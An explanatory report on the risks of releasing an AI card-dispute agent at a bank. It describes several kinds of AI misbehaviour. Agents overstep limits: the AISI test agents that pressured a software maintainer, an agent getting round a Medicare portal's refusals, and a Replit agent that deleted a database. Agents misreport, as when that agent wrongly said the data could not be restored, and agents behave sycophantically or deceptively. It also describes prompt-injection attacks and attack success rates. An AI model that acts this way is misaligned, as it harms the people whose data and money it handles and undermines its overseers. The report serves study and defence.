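Before each step, the code around the model joins the bank's instructions, the customer's email, the text of the receipt and the transaction records into one long input. The model then predicts what should come next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and outside data in this way. Developers can label the parts and train the model to put the bank's instructions first, but training only makes the model tend to do this, and no separate software enforces it.

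In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C writes that language models have no such separation, and he thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", something with authority that an outsider can persuade to misuse it. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the task may not suit a language model.

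### What the usual security checks would find

Suppose the bank's security team runs its four usual checks on the agent before release:

- Code scanning looks for dangerous patterns in the program, such as a password left in the code or a form that is open to SQL injection. The code that passes the receipt to the model does exactly what its programmer intended, so the scanner has no faulty line to report.
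- Dependency scanning compares the software's components with lists of known vulnerabilities. It could find an outdated library for opening PDF files. It would not flag the model, because following instructions in text is how the model normally works, and there is no corrected version to install.
- Penetration testers try to break in. They might find a login page that allows unlimited guesses. They could also find a prompt injection, but only if the bank asks them to attack the agent through its emails and attachments. If they try for three days and fail, the bank knows only that those people failed in three days.
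- An access review checks that each account has only the permissions it needs. It might reveal that the agent can open mortgage records, which would be well worth fixing. But the agent needs permission to pay refunds, and the attacker uses that same permission.

The agent could pass all four checks without anyone making a mistake. The checks are still necessary, because a stolen password or an unnecessary permission would make any attack worse. The team might add a filter that blocks suspicious phrases, but David C is wary of such filters because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

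### EchoLeak

In 2025, the security firm Aim Security found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and documents. An outsider's email could make the assistant retrieve internal data and disclose it to the outsider. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the flaw, calls this the first real-world attack of its type on a production system that worked without a click from the victim.

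*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft repaired its hosted service and reported no known attacks on customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a widely used product had this weakness, but not that criminals exploited it.

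A customer's release process would probably have recorded neither the flaw nor the repair, because both were in Microsoft's service. Monitoring can miss such flaws too. A related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, fixed in August 2025, could allow inbox data to be sent out from the provider's servers, so the transfer might not have appeared in the customer's own network logs.

### How often attacks worked in 2025

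CAISI's tests of January 2025 show how much the result depends on who writes the attacks. They used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework. It gives an agent an ordinary task in a simulated workplace, travel service, chat system or bank, and plants a malicious instruction in the data. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted such attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

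Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workplace tasks and tested them on others they had held back, and the success rate rose to 81%. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the system. A bank that tested only with published attacks would have recorded 11% and could have considered the agent fairly safe.

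CAISI also measured five malicious tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files. The average success rate was 57% on the first attempt and 80% within 25 attempts. Rates varied widely between the tasks, so a bank has good reason to report unauthorised payments and data leaks separately.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes that year's largest contest to make AI agents break their rules, which ran from 8 March to 6 April. The security firm Gray Swan, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, offered $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, including finance, healthcare and customer support. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

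Those totals give a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The study reports a higher rate, 12.7%, because it counts successes per user session. On that measure, indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as an illicit payment, the indirect rate was 36.8%. Contestants chose their own methods and targets, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. Still, the results suggest that a bank should worry more about instructions hidden in attachments than about what customers openly ask for.

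*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to get harmful answers. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

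Two of the defences mark or repeat the trusted instructions so that the model pays more attention to them. Fixed attacks beat these defences as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the automated search. Of four filters that scan text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Human contestants together broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

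These rates are not a forecast for the card-dispute agent. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when they attacked the filters they could see each filter's confidence score, whereas a fraudster sees only whether the refund arrives. Nasr and colleagues also concede that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks, and most of the attacks a bank receives may well be unsophisticated. But a supplier's claim of 0% is of little use unless the bank knows whether the attackers were allowed to adapt.

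Gray Swan's next contest, in late 2025, added a rule that in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final response, which a supervisor might rely on, gave no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants knew the exact action they had to cause and could read the conversation so far, which made their job easier than a real attacker's. But they could not build up an attack over several messages, as a customer in a long dispute could.

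More capable models were not reliably safer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones too. Banks that use different models could therefore all be vulnerable to the same malicious email.

### The rates published in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares models from several developers on 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan contest. The attacks cover 28 scenarios, and their aims include unintended payments and the theft of private data. The table shows how often an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once.

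| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic is comparing its own products with competitors' here, although Gray Swan, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute helped build the test.

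The card also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A change record that gave only the first figure would hide that the attacker had succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios. When Anthropic added probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, the success rate fell to 0.18% and the number of scenarios with a successful attempt fell to four.

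Anthropic argues that such tests overstate the danger, because real attackers don't know the exact set-up and each extra attempt makes detection more likely. Both points are fair, but an attacker may be able to practise elsewhere. OpenAI let its automated attacker, GPT-Red, practise in simulation and then aimed it at a vending machine run by an AI agent (The Hacker News, *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026). GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a $100 item for the same amount and cancelled another customer's order. A fraudster could similarly rehearse on an imitation of the bank's agent, built on the same model, before emailing the bank.

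The tests may also understate the danger. Contestants wrote the 1,130 attacks before Opus 5 existed, and Shade had trained on earlier models for the coding test. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% came from tuning attacks to the new model. Anthropic usually pays outsiders to attack each new model directly, but it had not finished setting this up for Opus 5 when it published the card.

In a later case, Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to attack its coding agent, Claude Code, in a mode where an automatic safety check replaces the user's approval. According to Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that agent and succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time. His sample was small, but he found a weakness that the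 720 earlier runs had missed, and one successful attack is enough to cause a problem for a bank.

OpenAI's figures show why the type of attack matters. GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's test of direct injection, The Hacker News reports, but the two are almost level on indirect attacks in the table above. In October, OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that opens attachments, and it means that nearly three attacks in 100 succeeded. It comes from a different test, so it can't be ranked against Anthropic's.

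Attackers who persist in a conversation are a further risk. Cisco tested 15 models with direct attacks, and Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from low single digits to nearly 25% when attackers could continue over several messages. The rates for Claude models rose to between 11% and 16%, while those for Amazon's Nova models fell. Turning on reasoning roughly halved the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast, so a bank should record that setting as part of the agent configuration.

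Most of this evidence concerns models in simulated tasks. PromptArmor, a security vendor, built its *FrontierBreach* benchmark around business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and claims successful attacks on models from every leading provider. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has also opened a three-week public contest to attack agent products as companies run them. The contest's results should be more useful to a bank than another score for a model alone.

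### Better models and safer designs

There is strong evidence that the problem is shrinking for the best models as they improve. In February 2026, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases when it operated a computer through its screen, and in 57.1% with safeguards, VentureBeat reports. By July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of 14 such scenarios. Since 78.6% is 11 out of 14, Anthropic probably used the same scenarios both times. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios. By the calculation used earlier for clean runs, that result is still consistent with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

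Good scores have also gone out of date quickly. Anthropic dropped an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases. Yet Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5, failed at least once in 23 of the 40 coding scenarios. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the common tests had become too easy for OpenAI's latest models, but that the company's previous models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red.

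If 20 of the bank's 2,000 daily cases contained an attack as good as those in the Gray Swan set, one would succeed about every 25 days at Opus 5's July single-attempt rate of 0.2%. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1%, about four would succeed each week. The number of attacks is invented and the bank's own rates could be quite different, but the choice of model clearly matters. A bank might well accept losing £200 every 25 days, but would find a leak of customers' records at the same rate much harder to accept.

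The second reply is that good design can limit the damage even when an attack succeeds. David C recommends doing this with fixed safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do. If the refund tool pays only the original card and never more than £200, no wording in a receipt can change that. If the agent can open only the records of the customer whose case it is handling, it can't leak anybody else's. Microsoft has gone further with FIDES, a design that controls how information from untrusted sources can flow through an agent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

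The 2026 attack rates neither support nor undermine this second reply, because they measure how often the model follows hidden instructions, not how much harm results. Anthropic's probes are a partial exception, but they can fail to recognise some attacks. The case for fixed limits rests on how software works and holds for exactly the actions the limits cover, so an attacker can still obtain every refund of £200 or less if the model accepts the receipt.

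David C quotes a stricter rule that would close that gap. When a model reads something from an outsider, it should have only that outsider's privileges. The card-dispute agent could then look up the customer's own transactions and prepare a claim, but a member of staff would have to approve the payment, as in most UK firms today. They would need to read the receipt itself and not just the agent's summary, since a successful attack may leave no sign in the summary.

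## Permitted actions outside the assigned task

An agent can misuse its authority even when nobody attacks it. An out-of-scope action is one that the agent's permissions allow but its assigned task forbids or does not call for. For example, the card-dispute agent could refund a payment that the customer mentioned but never disputed. The refund tool would not stop it, because the bank has given the agent permission to pay refunds.

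### What an access review can find

An access review would let the card-dispute agent keep its access to transaction records, because it can't settle disputes without them. But that permission covers every customer, while a typical case needs the records of only one.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, express ordinary access control as a function. In simplified form:

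violation = 0 if the type of action is on the agent's allowed list, and 1 otherwise

The function depends only on which agent is acting and what type of action it proposes. It ignores the details of the action, everything the agent did earlier and anything other agents have done. Real systems can be somewhat more precise, as with the £200 limit, which takes the amount into account. But no permission list can specify whether a particular customer should get a refund on the evidence in their case.

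Bank staff, like AI agents, can often take actions their work doesn't require. A clerk can often open a neighbour's account, for example, and the bank relies on training, supervision and the threat of dismissal to prevent it. With an agent, the bank relies on written instructions, which make an out-of-scope action less likely but can't block it.

### Whose authority the agent uses

Access reviews work even less well if the agent has no identity of its own. The quickest way to connect an agent to a bank's systems is often to let it use an employee's login. The agent then gets all of that employee's permissions, including any left over from a previous job. The logs record its actions under the employee's name, so an investigator can't easily tell whether the agent or the employee opened a record. The bank also can't suspend the agent without locking out the employee.

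An agent that uses employees' logins can also defeat separation of duties. Suppose one employee prepares large refunds and another approves them, and both let the same agent work through their accounts. The agent could prepare a refund under one name and approve it under the other, but the access review would still show two people with properly separated roles.

A service account shared by several programs avoids tying the agent to a person but still hides which program acted. Giving the agent its own account solves that problem. Kaptein and colleagues propose a registered identity for each agent, with a named owner, a stated purpose, a risk classification and a list of its tools. APRA found that large Australian firms had not yet adapted their identity systems to agents.

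Even an agent with its own account usually has standing permissions, which remain valid between tasks. The card-dispute agent can pay a refund even when the customer only wants a copy of a receipt. A bank could instead grant permission for one customer's records when a case opens and withdraw it when the case closes. That would stop the agent from viewing a relative's account, though it could still pay the wrong refund in that customer's case.

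An agent may also find credentials that nobody meant it to use. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through 54,218 simulated coding tasks before releasing the model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one flagged case the agent extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. A review of the agent's own account permissions would not have covered that credential.

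### Two permitted steps that break a rule

Kaptein and colleagues describe a case in which every action is permitted and the result still breaks a rule. Banks that advise on takeovers keep an information barrier between their advisers, who know about deals before the market does, and their traders, who could profit from that knowledge. Suppose each side has its own agent:

1. The advisory agent opens the file on a pending takeover, as its permissions allow.
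2. It asks the trading agent for a summary of recent dealing in the target company's shares. It has permission to delegate tasks to that agent.
3. The trading agent reads trading records that it is entitled to read, and replies.

The advisory agent now holds information from both sides of the barrier. The request could also leak information in the other direction, because whoever receives a sudden question about one company could infer that something is happening at that company.

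Reviewers who checked each agent's permissions would find nothing wrong. Banning all delegation between the two agents would also stop harmless requests. The same question would be fine from an agent that had never opened the deal file. To catch the violation, the bank needs a rule about sequences of actions and a record that covers both agents.

The case shows that such a violation is possible, but not how often it happens. Kaptein and colleagues, all affiliated with the company Kyvvu, present no experiments.

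The card-dispute agent could break a similar rule by itself. Suppose a customer's transaction records include a note that the bank has reported the account for suspected money laundering. The agent's job requires it to read such notes, so that it doesn't pay refunds on reported accounts, and to email customers. If it mentions the report in an email explaining a delayed refund, it tips off the customer, which can be a crime in the UK. A filter that looks for card numbers or other customers' names would probably let the email through.

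### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents went well beyond their task, taking a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations.

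In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3%). These percentages are rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

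The conditions were unusual:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools.
- It had switched off the cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour in the public versions of these models.
- The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions made it look impossible within the permitted scope. But some agents exceeded their task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.
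- The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. According to OpenAI, they did not say how the agents could use the open internet.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its test environment. An access review would therefore have found that the agents' internet access was approved, although they used it for a different purpose from the one staff had granted it for. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July through general security monitoring and stopped all the runs within an hour. A bank makes the same kind of decision about access when it lets an agent use the web to look up merchants' addresses, though the task is much easier and the filters are on.

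### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI then tested whether other models would behave the same way. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) generated 100 scenarios with a difficult cyber task, earlier failed attempts and what looked like open internet access. They ran each scenario five times, again with the classifiers off. Separate language models simulated every tool's responses, so the agents could not reach any real system.

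GPT-6 Astra attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These figures include attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked. Some runs ended before the agent could attempt an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

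The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often the model would exceed an ordinary task. GPT-6 Astra also often remarked that parts of its environment might be simulated, and sometimes used this to justify an attack. Souly and colleagues accept that this may have raised the rate. They still find the results concerning, because the model broke its instructions whether or not the target was real, and it sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real.

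Clearer instructions greatly reduced attempts at out-of-scope attacks. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to out-of-scope behaviour, GPT-6 Astra attempted the attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in four of 49. A bank can easily add such a sentence to its agent's instructions, but relying on it alone would be unwise.

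In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The same automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated that reply as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. The bank's agent could make the same mistake if it emailed a supervisor about a refund and received an out-of-office message. The payment software should therefore check for approval itself instead of relying on the model to interpret a reply.

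### What an agent says about its task

A follow-up paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), ran eight models through AISI's 100 scenarios and recorded the reasons the models gave for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
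| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored as well as Opus 5.5, but mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might behave worse if the attack were easier. The low rates for newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because these models suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested.

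The researchers also replayed the July incident in simulation from just before the attack. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and harmful. Yet it continued the attack in every observed run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

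An approval file can easily include the agent's correct answers to questions about what it may and may not do. These results suggest that such answers are weak evidence of how it will behave. To test that, the bank has to give the agent a case, with working tools and a reason to exceed its permissions, and watch what it does. The experiments covered only cyber challenges, so they don't show how large the gap between an agent's answers and its behaviour would be in customer service.

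### OpenAI's opposite result

OpenAI ran its own test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when they face difficult or impossible tasks. Without OpenAI's production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. AISI, by contrast, had found GPT-5.6 Sol safer than GPT-6 Astra.

The published results don't explain the difference. The scenarios differed, and GPT-6 Astra may have learned to respect limits in situations like OpenAI's but not in those like AISI's. It may also have recognised more readily in one case that it was being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results can show. A bank that had seen only one of the two tests could have used its scores to justify choosing either model, depending on which test it saw.

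The 54,218 coding tasks are probably a better guide to ordinary work, because OpenAI based them on its own staff's use of its coding agent. Socket reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, or about six and 13 in every 10,000 tasks. At those rates, an agent handling 2,000 cases a day would seriously misbehave about once a day if it ran on GPT-6 Astra and nearly three times a day if it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Refunds offer fewer opportunities to misbehave than programming does, so the bank's rate could be much lower. GPT-6 Astra had fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or take excessive access in browsing and workplace tests.

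### The Replit and Medicare incidents

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. By his account, he had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

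The deletion was an out-of-scope action in the strict sense, because the agent had the access it needed and Lemkin had forbidden changes. A bank's access review might well have prevented it. Banks normally keep developers' tools away from live data, and a reviewer would have had good reason to question a coding agent's power to delete a production database.

In the second incident, on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. The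 deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The agent had no permission to open the non-public files. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusal. The incident is therefore not an example of a permitted action, although the research task was harmless and nobody had told the agent to break in. The lesson for a bank is to test what its agent does after a system refuses a request, which a test set in which every lookup succeeds would not reveal.

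Neither agent had been through a regulated firm's release process. Lemkin was experimenting with a commercial product, and OpenAI was running an internal agent. Services Australia, which operates Medicare, was the target of OpenAI's agent and had not deployed it. The two incidents show what agents can do, but not how often a bank's or hospital's release process approves such an agent.

### Incidents in regulated organisations

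A better test of the release process would be incidents in which a bank, insurer, hospital or public body approved an agent that later exceeded its task. APRA's letter describes no such incident, and AISI's findings and the Replit and Medicare cases do not qualify either. The lack of such incidents in these sources could mean that approved agents are safe, but it could also mean that they have little autonomy, or that organisations fail to notice or report what their agents do.

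Agents' safety may partly explain why there have been few incidents. Handling a dispute over a £30 payment is much easier than AISI's challenges, and the agent has few tools and little reason to look for another way to do the task. But the UK survey found very few firms with broadly autonomous agents, so there could be few incidents even if each such agent were fairly likely to cause one.

Detection is also poor. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't emailed Services Australia. OpenAI had found the breach by 12 August, but only through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister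 Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed it. An approved agent's out-of-scope action would be even harder to notice, because it uses a valid account and breaks no technical barrier. For example, if the card-dispute agent read a relative's account and then decided the claim correctly, the customer would have no reason to complain.

Organisations can also be slow to report what they do find. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia 83 days after the breach. The agency itself took at least 50 days after learning of a breach to report 117 of 165 data breaches that it disclosed to Australia's privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Those breaches were not about AI agents, but they show how long an incident can go unreported even when the law requires a report.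 The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

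## Who approves the release, and on what evidence

Because organisations can be slow to notice what an agent has done, a lot depends on the decision to let it go live. The FCA's 2021 review provides a baseline by measuring how such decisions turn out for ordinary software. It analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019.

### The record of change advisory boards

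The main sample had 23 firms, seven of them insurers. Overall, 1.6% of their changes caused an incident. The rate was 3.8% for the nearly 68,000 major changes, which firms considered high-risk or high-impact. These percentages are approximate because the review gives two totals for incidents, 13,767 and nearly 20,000.

Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. The FCA suggests that many boards act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the finding as a tendency towards "rubber-stamping".

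A careful board can have a high approval rate. If 3.8% of major changes would cause incidents, a board that foresaw all of these incidents would still approve the other 96.2%. Teams may also prepare more carefully when they expect questions, or withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. And a board can improve a change without rejecting it, for example by insisting on a better rollback plan. Major changes are the most complex, so their higher failure rate doesn't prove that review is useless.

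The failures are more worrying than the approvals, because a board that rejected nothing in 2019 must have approved every faulty change it saw. Major changes caused 2,600 incidents across the 23 firms, an average of about 113 each. To judge its own board, a firm would need to know which changes the board had delayed or altered, and how those changes turned out.

A bank can't apply these rates to agents, because the FCA defined an incident as an unplanned interruption to an IT service, a drop in its quality, or the failure of a component. If the card-dispute agent followed a hidden instruction in a receipt and paid an invalid claim, every service would still be running and the bank might not log an incident. Fraudsters could therefore exploit the agent every week without worsening the bank's change figures.

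### Research on external approval

The best-known research on whether outside approval makes software safer comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research team unrelated to the EU Act of the same name. The team studies DevOps, a way of working in which the people who write software share responsibility for running it.

DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) groups survey respondents by how often they release software, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they recover from failures and what share of their changes fail. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if a board or senior manager had to approve significant changes. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. They suspected that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches, and their data supported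 this.

The survey has several weaknesses as evidence about banks:

- The researchers recruited people through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, so the sample probably leans towards organisations that already know about DevOps.
- Respondents estimated their own failure rates by choosing a band, and the best band ran from 0% to 15%. The FCA's 1.6% and 3.8% both fall inside it, so the survey couldn't have distinguished between them.
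- It measured everything at one moment. Organisations often add approvals after a run of failures, as the DORA team itself notes. Approval could therefore be helping firms that started with more failures, and the survey would not show it.

Other evidence is consistent with this, though it is also only correlational. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board was not correlated with failure rates, while effective change management in general was correlated with much better availability. In the FCA's review, firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. Firms that used DevOps for more of their work had a slightly higher failure rate, but the FCA considered the sample too small for a firm conclusion.

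This is a good reason not to send every wording edit to a board. It is much weaker evidence on whether an expert should examine an agent before its first release, because none of these studies measured how software behaves under attack.

### What the approver of an agent sees

A board usually decides from a summary. For the card-dispute agent, the change record might contain these three entries:

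| Entry in the change record | What the board learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| All 240 test cases passed | The agent can settle ordinary disputes | How often it fails over repeated runs, and whether anybody tried to manipulate it |
| Staff can return to manual handling within 15 minutes | How long an interruption would last | How the bank would recover refunds already paid or emails already sent |
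| Risk rating: medium | How much an outage would disrupt customers | How much an attacker could obtain with the agent's authority |

All three entries could be accurate. The risk rating may cause the most harm, because it determines how closely anyone reads the rest. A project team could honestly rate the agent as medium risk because customers can still use their cards if it stops working.

AI developers' release documents cover more of this behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on prompt injection, obeying restrictions, respecting warnings, deceiving users and unintended communication between agents. It also covers outside tests by AISI and Apollo Research. The bank's board could ask for the card, but none of the tests it describes will have used the bank's refund tool.

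### Who is able to challenge the evidence

Better evidence helps only if the approvers can understand it and act on it. The 2011 US guidance on model risk at banks, since replaced, used the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

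A change advisory board usually has the influence, because it can refuse a release, and its members may also be independent of the project. But an expert in payment networks may not know that a 0% attack success rate means little if the attackers couldn't adapt to the defence. Firms at the FCA's workshops wanted boards to include both technical and business experts, and APRA expects risk and audit teams to have the skills to assess agents independently.

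An AI specialist may be competent to assess the agent but have no influence over its release, because the project's sponsor can treat a warning as advice and go ahead. A specialist whose bonus depends on launching the agent also has a reason to accept a weak test, even if somebody else formally signs the approval.

A simple check is to give the approver a test report with a serious gap, such as attacks run only on an earlier model version, and see whether they notice it and can stop the release.

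### Two release decisions at OpenAI

Two decisions OpenAI made about its own models show how much an approval depends on which evidence the approvers trust. OpenAI developed the models, so these decisions are not examples of a bank's or hospital's release process.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable figures, and it decided to release the update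 based on the figures.

By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company described the release as "the wrong call".

The user trial was especially poor evidence because people tend to like a model that agrees with them. A bank could make the same mistake by relying on customer satisfaction scores, which would probably rise if the card-dispute agent started to pay every claim.

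OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model also fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation".

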